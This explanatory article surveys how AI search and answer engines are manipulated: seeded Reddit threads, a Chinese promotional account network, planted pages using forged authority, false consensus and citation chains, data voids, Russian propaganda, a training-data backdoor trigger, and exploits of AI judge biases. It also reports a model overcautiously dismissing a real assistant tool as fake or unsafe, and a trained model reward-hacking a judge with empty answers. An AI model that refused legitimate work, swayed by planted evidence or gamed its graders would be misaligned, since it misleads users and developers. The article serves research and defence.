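Sellers already seem to be trying this. Members of the Reddit community r/biohackers discuss supplements and experimental drugs, including peptides, which range from approved medicines to substances tested only in animals. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the community's moderators were banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies were using the community to influence AI answers. Members can still discuss both in weekly threads, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026).

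A moderator said the more elaborate campaigns start with a vague question that almost everyone has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. The thread attracts many replies, which the moderator believes makes AI systems more likely to use it. Accounts working for a brand then mention its products in ways that look natural. These accounts may first post about unrelated subjects, a practice known as "warming up". Others belong to real people who are paid to post. PPC Land also describes RedRover, a company that openly advertises AI agents to write Reddit posts for this purpose.

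The same community's moderator later described an example to 404 Media for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A user had asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After several replies, the user added a link to the app and said that people kept asking about it. The moderator, who eventually deleted the thread, believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

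None of these reports shows that a planted post changed an AI answer. They also depend on moderators' often uncertain judgment about who was behind the posts. One moderator, quoted by TechSpot, described detection as mostly pattern recognition and worried about punishing innocent users. Moderators can't realistically ban all restaurant recommendations, and Tingwei Zhang, who worked on the deep-research study, points out that a planted one can look exactly like a diner's honest tip.

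Reddit says it uses human reviewers and automated tools to remove manipulated content, and that it will ask suspicious accounts that appear automated to verify that a human runs them. Zhang's coauthor Harold Triedman argues that AI companies have in effect left the checking to Reddit's volunteer moderators and Wikipedia's editors. As AI systems rely more on these sites, the volunteers receive more spam.

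### Hundreds of accounts, one network

The Reddit reports describe individual campaigns, but Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped a much larger operation on Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai, three Chinese platforms where users publish articles. They first paid a GEO company for two articles about a fictitious business. The accounts that published those articles had also promoted other clients, so the researchers searched for those clients' names to find more accounts, then repeated the process.

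An account had to show at least one sign of coordination to count as part of the network. It might promote several clients, share headlines with another account promoting the same client, or post about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. A person who was not shown these signs checked a sample of Bilibili accounts and judged that about 92% of those the rule had accepted belonged to the network.

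The researchers analyzed 1,985 accounts and estimated that these accounts had published 466,357 promotional articles. The total is uncertain because only 11% of the headlines named a client the researchers had identified, and they classified the rest by wording, software and the account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of a small sample.

Many accounts used names that suggested a news outlet or an expert, and mixed promotions with reposted news. Yet the median account on Bilibili had nine followers, and about two-thirds of the main group of Bilibili accounts had published a promotion as their first article. Such accounts can be worth running only if search engines and AI assistants find their articles.

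The network also created false agreement by repeating the same claims across many accounts. One headline pattern, for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times across 215 accounts. For a bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles between June 2024 and September 2026. Many ranked bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. The brand or the hierarchy appeared in the titles of 51 of the 98 references behind those answers.

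To measure the articles' reach, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in nine categories that the network targeted. At least 4.5% of the 1,580 pages that the assistants cited came from network accounts. Including likely copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%. Counting every page that named the client raises it to 20%, but that overstates the amount of planted content because it includes genuine coverage. By the strictest count, the share was 18% for Wenxin and zero for ChatGPT. Wenxin's share was high largely because it often cites Baijiahao, which Baidu owns.

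In a second set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time. This comparison can't establish that planted articles work, though the paper presents it as a demonstration that they do. The clients include real brands with some independent coverage, and nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them without the planted articles. Clients that published more articles weren't named more often. Answers that cited a page naming a client named that client 59% of the time, compared with 15% for answers that didn't cite such a page, but the brand's existing popularity could explain both the page and the mention.

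In March 2026, China Central Television used ranked lists as evidence in its report on the invented wristband. Ranking headlines fell from 50% of promotions by the network's main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while headlines phrased as buyers' questions rose from 14% to 22%. The network may have been trying to avoid detection, or its clients may have wanted different headlines. The number of accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall after the broadcast.

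### Can planted content help buyers?

A company with a good product but little publicity might argue that planting content helps buyers find the product. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* describes a mathematical model that Chenxi Liao, Tony Ke and Xiaoyan Xu used to examine this argument. Their examples of "synthetic content" include posting a question on a forum and answering it from another account. The study is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often companies do this or how well it works.

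In the model, a good product attracts genuine praise, while the maker of a poor one has to invent it. The AI can't tell real praise from fake and recommends any product with enough favorable content. Buyers then research the product themselves, and those who discover planted content think less of the product, even if it is good.

The effect of planted content on buyers depends on how bad the poor products are. If they are terrible, allowing it harms buyers, and a good company caught using it may be mistaken for a seller of terrible products. If the poor products are mediocre, planted content can help buyers by making them aware of more choices. The researchers conclude that a complete ban could backfire.

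Economists had a similar disagreement about fake reviews, and the evidence from Amazon supported the pessimists. There is no comparable sales evidence for AI answers. The optimistic result also depends on buyers checking a product after the AI suggests it. If they don't, they never discover the deception, and the company faces no penalty.

Liao distinguishes synthetic content from fake reviews because companies aim synthetic content at AI systems and don't necessarily want to mislead people. This distinction is weak for a staged conversation on a public forum, because people read it too. Such a conversation would also fail Martinez's test that a page be open about its commercial interest.

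### One forged study or three false witnesses

Chen and colleagues' SearchGEO test compares different kinds of planted evidence on the same questions. The researchers ran 13 models on its 44 tasks, which are split evenly between health, finance, law and consumer technology. In each task, the manipulator promotes an invented product or service. The models searched through software that returned real Google results but replaced the top result or the top three with fake pages.

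An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the invented product, even if it added a general warning such as "consult a professional". The fake pages always appeared in the results of the first search, so these success rates correspond to the deep-research study's rate of mentions after exposure.

The researchers tested five kinds of manipulation. They tried hidden text in two versions, which gives six rows in the table.

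| Method | What the model receives | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text: instruction | A command that human visitors can't see | 0.3% |
| Hidden text: claim | A false claim that human visitors can't see | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | A false claim in the snippet but not on the page | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page that resembles research or expert advice | 14.2% |
| False consensus | Three different kinds of page that agree without citing one another | 24.8% |
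| Authority plus citation chain | A supposed authority, a review citing it, and a forum thread citing both | 37.2% |

The hidden-text results show most directly that evidence works better than commands. On Gemini 3 Flash, a hidden command succeeded 2.3% of the time, while a false claim hidden in the same places succeeded 18.2% of the time. The citation chain was the most successful method overall, although its review and forum thread add no real evidence because both depend on the same invented finding. A careful reader would count the three pages as one source. For consumer technology, which includes antivirus software, the chain succeeded in 65.7% of cases.

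Attack success rates varied widely between models. No attacks succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while 31.4% succeeded on Gemini 3 Flash. Smaller or cheaper models were often more vulnerable than others in the same family. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the invented product in 12.5% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 20.1%, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. People using a cheaper service may therefore get less protection without knowing it.

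False consensus used three pages and forged authority only one, so the researchers also ran tests with Gemini 3 Flash in which they varied the number of pages. The success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two distinct agreeing sources and 77% with three. Showing the same authoritative page two or three times made almost no difference. Placing the fake pages at the top, middle or bottom of the results also made little difference.

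The researchers attribute the rise to the diversity of the sources. A simpler explanation may be that each new page gives the manipulator another chance to sway the model. If one page succeeds 39% of the time and the pages act independently, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.61³, which is also 77%. The experiment shows that several different pages work better than one on this model, but not whether their agreement adds anything beyond the extra chances.

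### Partial influence and excessive caution

An attack can influence an answer without producing a recommendation. SearchGEO scores each answer from 0, when it matches the correct reference answer, to 1, when it fully adopts the manipulator's claim. A neutral mention of the invented product scores about 0.25. SearchGEO then subtracts the same model's score on the same question without fake pages.

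Among answers that did not recommend the product, 15.0% shifted by at least 0.3 when the model saw a citation chain, compared with 9.6% for forged authority and 8.8% for false consensus. Some of this movement is probably ordinary variation, because about 2.5% of answers shifted as far after hidden instructions, which had almost no effect on average. Even so, a success rate based only on recommendations misses some of a manipulator's influence.

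A model can also avoid bad recommendations by rejecting good and bad options alike. Chen and colleagues examined this with "skills", add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. They asked for skills for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant, in ten situations where a mistake could have serious consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the perfect score in the main test, gave no useful answer in any of the ten, even when there were no fake pages. In eight, it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe.

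By contrast, when the search results included three fake pages, GPT-5.4 mini recommended an invented skill every time and supplied the command to install it. It gave sensible answers to all ten questions when the results were genuine. A user who followed the bad advice could install software chosen by the manipulator. In a wider test covering three families of skills, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

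This is a big change for GPT-5.4 mini, which had recommended the invented product in only 0.8% of cases in the main test. It usually searched only once in that test, and the researchers think GPT models rely more on what they learned in training. That would help with antivirus software, where the leading brands appear in the training data, but not with new add-ons that don't. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

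Claude's caution seems to depend on both the product and the stakes. In four of the situations, the researchers replaced a risky task with a harmless one, such as summarizing flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then stopped dismissing OpenClaw as fake or unsafe, though most of its answers were still unhelpful. It also didn't make this mistake with eight ordinary developer tools. The numbers are small, but they show that a low attack success rate is not enough to call a model reliable. A small company with a real product could lose customers to a model that treats everything unfamiliar as a scam.

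### Do newer models resist better?

The models in SearchGEO came out between 2025 and May 2026. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for ten models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The researchers added 770 fake pages to a collection of about 72,000 real web pages and gave the models 120 shopping questions. The models could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open.

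The false claim about each invented brand stayed the same across three levels, but its presentation changed. At the first level, a personal or community post simply asserted the claim. The second placed it in a natural-looking guide, ranking or review. The third added apparent proof, such as ratings, certifications and user feedback. The table gives the share of answers that recommended the invented brand, even weakly, counting only answers where the model had seen the brand.

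| Model | Bare claim | In a guide or review | With apparent proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% |
| Average of all ten models | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% |

Adding apparent proof made the manipulation more effective on most models, but the bare claim alone produced most of the effect. Kimi K3 was no easier to mislead with proof than without it. Small differences mean little because each percentage seems to be based on only about 60 answers.

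These results are hard to reconcile with Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score unless the type of question matters. The newer test doesn't look unusually hard, judging by DeepSeek V4 Flash, the one model included in both. SearchGEO's forged authority, false consensus and citation chains had an average success rate of 39% against it, close to the 36% to 44% here. Claude Opus 4.8 may be easier to sway on ordinary shopping questions than Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on health, money and law. Claims also swayed Claude Sonnet 5 in the experiment by Caville and colleagues described earlier, in which edited pages put the chosen business first in 62 of 124 trials across two models.

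Bi and colleagues compared repeated searching with a single search on Kimi K3 and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Both models recommended invented brands less often when they could keep searching, but they didn't become reliably better at identifying why the evidence was poor.

The models rarely checked the claims. In about 2% of cases, they searched for independent evidence about the invented brand and then opened a new page that the manipulator hadn't planted. A warning in the prompt raised this to 17%, but the models still recommended the brand 38.6% of the time when the fake pages included apparent proof.

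## Topics on which little else has been written

A data void is a topic or phrase on which so little exists that a new page faces almost no competition. If one party wrote all the existing pages, every page that an answer engine retrieves will agree. The models that Bi and colleagues tested rarely looked for independent evidence about an invented brand, but in a data void, looking would not have helped much.

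Cross-checking works because false claims usually attract contradiction. Suppose an antivirus maker says its product stops a certain kind of attack, and an office manager thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true (odds of 1 to 9). She searches and finds nobody who disagrees. If nobody ever contradicts true claims, the odds become:

odds = (1/9) × 1 / *P*(no contradiction, if the claim is false)

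In a data void, where little has been written, a search that finds nothing contradicting a claim is almost no evidence that the claim is true, though it looks as reassuring as it would on a well-covered topic. For example, assume that a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true and that reviewers never contradict true claims. On a well-covered topic, reviewers might contradict 90% of false claims, so finding no contradiction raises the odds to (1/9) × 1/0.1, which is a 53% chance. In a data void, they might contradict only 5% of false claims, so the same result raises the chance to just 10.5%.

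An answer engine can't reject every claim that has only one source, though. An honest start-up's first product also begins in a data void, because only the company has written about it.

### A hot-dog champion and a made-up concept

In 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain heard that one article on a personal website could change what AI tools tell other people. He tested this by publishing a post titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own site, which gets little traffic. The post claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and cited a recent contest in South Dakota. Germain described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

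Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the job took Germain about 20 minutes and led both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to describe him as talented. The trick worked because AI tools, as Futurism explains, search the web for answers that their training data lacks, and Germain had written the article that matched the question. Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic, which made it easy to dominate but also means that hardly anyone would have asked the question without Germain's prompting.

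*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly failed. A made-up concept has no rival pages, so a search for it can lead only to the planted posts, which may explain the difference.

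### Fifty-six invented topics

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) built data voids to find out what makes them work. The manipulator in their study can publish ordinary web pages but can't alter the search engine or the model, and uses no hidden instructions. The manipulator chooses the kind of void, the website and how the page is written.

The researchers use "priming" to mean that a user has already heard a claim somewhere and asks about it in roughly the manipulator's words. They assume this happens. In their example, a seller on a parents' forum praises an invented supplement called Ulvexa and urges others to look it up. A parent who then asks whether Ulvexa is safe for children reaches the seller's page, but one who asks which supplements are safe for children probably doesn't.

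The researchers tested five kinds of void, which Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd had described for ordinary search engines in 2019.

| Kind of void | Why reliable text is scarce | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Good reports have not appeared yet | Why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red |
| New term | The manipulator coined it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", where sensors are switched off |
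| Outdated term | Serious writers have stopped using it | "Heart balm actions", an old kind of lawsuit, given a new meaning |
| Alternative wording | Good pages use another name | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication |
| Loaded question | Good sources don't discuss the conspiracy theory | Why governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas |

Researchers invented 56 harmless claims and had ChatGPT write one page of 700 to 1,000 words about each. They put 20 pages on a website more than six years old, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover.

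After 25 days, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were each asked about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, and gave 504 answers in total. An attempt counted as a success if the answer cited the page, used its content without credit or merely listed its link. By that measure, 31% of attempts succeeded.

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
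| Established website | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All pages | 33% | 30% | 30% |

Guerra and colleagues conclude that users can't protect themselves much by choosing a different model. The totals support this, but the results for each type of website differ widely between models. On the established website, Gemini surfaced the planted pages twice as often as ChatGPT did, while on the submitted new sites ChatGPT surfaced them three times as often as Gemini. The researchers didn't test statistically whether the effect of the website varied between models. If the pattern holds beyond these 41 pages, a manipulator could choose a website to suit the system their audience uses.

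Of the 149 answers that cited or used the planted content, 40 contained a warning or expressed doubt, so the 31% also doesn't measure how often the models treated the claims as true. The other 109 were 22% of all the answers.

Planting pages worked best for breaking news, where the odds of success were 3.6 times the average for the five kinds of void, and worst for loaded questions, where they were 0.29 times the average. All nine answers about green jackets as political branding at an AI summit in New Delhi cited the planted page, but none of the nine about 5G towers cited the page planted on that topic, which was on the same established website. The researchers suggest that search engines favor recent pages and that loaded questions make the models more careful, but they tested neither explanation.

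### Page features that stopped mattering

Before publishing anything, Guerra and colleagues tried to find out which page features help. They collected 15 features from earlier work on GEO, then gave ChatGPT 282 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search puzzles. They compared the pages that ChatGPT retrieved or cited with those it didn't, and picked five features.

| Feature | Odds of retrieval | Odds of citation, once retrieved |
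|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | × 2.26 | × 1.71 |
| Statistics | × 2.11 | × 1.17 |
| References in the text | × 1.34 | × 1.22 |
| Safety guidance | × 1.25 | no clear effect |
| Summary near the top | no effect | × 1.32 |

In the data voids, the 46 pages with all five of these features did no better than the 10 pages with none, after allowing for the other conditions. The obvious explanation is that such features help a page beat its competitors, and a page in a void has no competitors. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect, because only 10 pages lacked the features. The BrowseComp results may also partly reflect differences between websites that use technical terms and statistics and those that don't. Chen and Koudas avoided this problem by comparing pages on the same site.

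### What users and answer engines can do

Asking skeptically did little to keep the planted pages out of answers. They appeared in 28% of answers to skeptical questions, 31% for neutral ones and 34% for excited ones, differences small enough to be chance. Skeptical questions did produce more warnings, which accompanied the planted content in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for neutral questions. When the researchers added more of the manipulator's vocabulary to the neutral questions, the success rate rose to 38–39% on all three systems, so a manipulator gains by teaching people to use that vocabulary in their questions.

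Guerra and colleagues propose that answer engines restore some of the clues that a list of search results gives, such as an odd mix of blogs and forums with no reputable source. They also want models to express uncertainty more clearly and flag claims that have little support. They did not test these remedies, and they acknowledge that separating disinformation from a minority view or a new idea may require human judgment.

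The study cost $1,080. The models it tested, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the newest. The claims it planted were deliberately harmless, so the rates might differ for health advice or war. But each void had only one planted page, and a real campaign could publish many.

### Does the Pravda network groom chatbots?

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

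The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and had counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

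In their own test, researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from both Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Almost all of those 34 came from Copilot, and four of them used the Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, but about a third of them treated the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

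References to Pravda sites depended heavily on the type of question. Five questions from NewsGuard led to 14 of the references. Another five closely matched obscure stories found only on Pravda sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, and led to the other 20. The remaining three covered famous false claims that reputable outlets had already debunked, and by the paper's breakdown, none of the 96 answers to them referred to a Pravda site.

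Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced references across all kinds of questions, so data voids explain the pattern better. The pattern is good evidence against the idea that millions of articles can drown out reliable coverage of a well-known event. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because someone who fills data voids on purpose would produce the same pattern. Guerra and colleagues filled voids deliberately, using one page for each. Alyukov and colleagues also note that people can create voids artificially.

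Leaked documents provide better evidence of intent. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes 73 documents that Bloomberg reviewed in June 2026. They come from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm, and outline a program that uses fake think tanks, news outlets and imitations of Wikipedia to make Russia's version of events look trustworthy to search engines and AI systems. These plans don't show that the program worked, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

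Like Russia, Israel is trying to influence chatbots' answers. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) reports that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing opinion in the United States, and that some of its wider influence budget has paid for online material meant for chatbots to pick up, including anonymous articles. The spending doesn't show whether any chatbots' answers changed.

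### Why the rates run from 5% to 71%

Later studies of Russian propaganda have produced both higher and lower figures than NewsGuard's, largely because they used different questions and counted different outcomes.

*GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), written for the think tank Demos, uses material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but it was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote questions in English, French and German. One narrative was that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products.

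Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports on 3,000 answers from five models. In 16.6% of them, the models endorsed a sanctioned group's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. The answers contained 437 different links to the group's material across many sites, which made one source look like several.

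The Demos researchers believe the group configured its sites for AI systems. They found that 98% of the pages they audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This is weak evidence of a plan, because websites are normally open to crawlers unless their owners restrict them. *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots play along with leading questions about made-up stories roughly one time in six, but rejects the conclusion that Russia rigged the sites for this purpose. OpenAI also objected that the researchers had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a retired model that was available only to developers.

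To test the worst case, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers about contested or false claims, and Mistral did so in 71%.

However, an answer can repeat a claim without presenting it as true. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, while Mistral answered yes. When GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about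 20% and 34% of all their answers.

GDI also blocked 191 known sites from Claude's search results. In a set of 34 answers, the number that drew on those sites fell from 30 to 1. But blocking them didn't supply the reliable reporting that was missing, and the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other).

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) is by far the largest study. Its software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to the questions about propaganda matched the Kremlin's narrative, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

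| Researchers | How they chose questions | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from the Pravda network, many of them obscure | Repeating the claim, apparently even to flag it | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten narrow claims and three famous ones | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 lurid narratives from one sanctioned group | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
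| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Thousands drawn from propaganda and news | Matching the Kremlin's narrative | under 10% |

None of these figures measures how often ordinary users see propaganda, because the test questions were not a sample of what users ask. Suppose one in every thousand questions about the war falls into a data void, and models repeat the false claim in 70% of those cases. The false claims would then appear in 0.07% of answers about the war. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would replace the one-in-a-thousand guess with a measurement. Even then, an average could hide much higher exposure in a community whose members had all heard the same rumor and looked it up.

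*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of chatbot answers about the invasion cited sources attributable to the Russian state, though an answer can cite a source without agreeing with it. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested false claims from Russia, China and Iran. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than ordinary search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A person who checks a rumor with a quick search may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who asks a chatbot.

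### What a model remembers

Published text can also influence a model's answers without any search, if the developer includes it in the training data. The effect may last after the original page is gone. However, the publisher has to wait for a new model and usually can't tell whether its text was included.

The best evidence that political text works this way comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a set of six studies published in Nature. In two of them, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. Chinese and English text differ in many ways besides state control, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause. The researchers use it to link commercial models to the state media influence they found in their other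 studies, and conclude that governments now have a stronger incentive to control the media.

A state's share of the available text is largest in languages with little other writing online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. In Uyghur, spoken mainly in western China, state media supplied 17.8% of the kind of web data used to train models, the highest share in any language. A whole language can therefore be close to a data void on some political subjects.

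Governments can also create a void by censoring opposing views. Russian law suppresses text that contradicts the state's position on certain subjects, so web pages in Russian tend to agree about them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) attributes that agreement to the law and not to a real consensus, and the developers of the language model TildeOpen therefore filter its Russian-language training data. Without filtering, the model would learn from pages where the lack of contradiction is almost no evidence that a claim is true.

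It is much less clear how much text it takes to change what a model learns in training. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 documents could teach a model to produce gibberish whenever it was given a secret trigger phrase, and that the number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. But a secret phrase is a kind of data void, because the rest of the training data contains nothing about it. A company that wants a model to prefer its antivirus product, or a government that wants its account of a war accepted, has to outweigh everything others have written on the subject. The 250-document result doesn't show how many articles that would take.

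## What AI judges and shopping agents reward

AI evaluators have biases, such as favoring the first item they read. An interested party can sway an evaluator by adapting a text to these biases, without using false evidence or hidden commands. Researchers have measured such biases in models that grade other models' answers, review papers, screen CVs and shop on customers' behalf.

Operators use models as judges because models are cheap and often agree with people. GPT-4's verdicts on chat assistants matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). Some of the remaining disagreements are predictable, which lets submitters exploit them.

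### Position, length, tone and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to choose an item because of where it appears. To isolate it, researchers show a judge the same two items twice, in opposite orders. Suppose a judge picks the antivirus maker's product description when it comes first, but picks a rival's when the rival's comes first. The quality of the descriptions can't explain both verdicts. Over many such pairs, each position should win half the time, however good the items are:

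position bias = |share of comparisons won by the first item − 0.5|

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured position bias in 21 judges in March and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost neutral (0.004), while GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, which means one position won about 58% of comparisons, excluding ties. The small open model Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, at 0.192, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. Both gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated tests, so an operator who checks only for consistency would miss the bias.

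Length bias is a preference for longer text regardless of what it contains. Norman and colleagues looked for it in ordinary pairs of answers by calculating the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a more direct test, using pairs in which one answer is lengthened with filler. The table compares the results for five judges that appear in both studies. Zero means no preference, and a positive number means longer answers were preferred.

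| Judge | Correlation, ordinary answers | Preference, padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias is now small. But a correlation this close to zero is odd, because the longer of two ordinary answers is often more complete, so even an unbiased judge should choose it somewhat more often. The padding test is a better guide for submitters because it separates length from substance, and it suggests that padding still works on some judges and backfires on others. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that also read images were even more vulnerable to wordiness than to position.

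*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* lists a preference for a confident, authoritative tone, even in wrong answers, among the known biases. The evidence for this bias is mixed, since Wan and colleagues found that a more confident tone did not make web pages more convincing to models. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers have to change how confident a text sounds without changing its claims.

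Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own text, is the hardest bias to isolate. A judge may prefer its own text simply because that text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, so researchers need a separate measure of quality, such as human verdicts on the same pairs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling text as the judge's own or as someone else's also biases verdicts, in both directions.

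### How empty answers won in 2024 and 2025

AI developers often advertise their models' scores on benchmarks where a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could cheat on these benchmarks, using a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the null model won 86.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best verified score was 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best was 8.96.

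Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. The successful reply copied the layout of the judge's prompt and included a command, so it was partly a prompt injection. It led the judge to compare two fake, empty answers instead of the real ones. Since neither was better, the judge picked the first, as it tends to do. The length correction, meant to stop long answers from winning unfairly, raised this short reply's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

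The judge was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, so these win rates say little about current judges.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some AI judges accept answers with no content. These judges were given the correct answer and only had to say whether a submitted answer matched it. Developers use such verdicts as rewards when they train other models. The problem appeared when one of these training runs collapsed. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only stock opening phrases, because the judge kept marking them correct.

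The researchers then tried ten empty answers, including punctuation marks, a blank space and stock phrases. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 51%. The rate was 10% for GPT-4o and below 1% for OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4.

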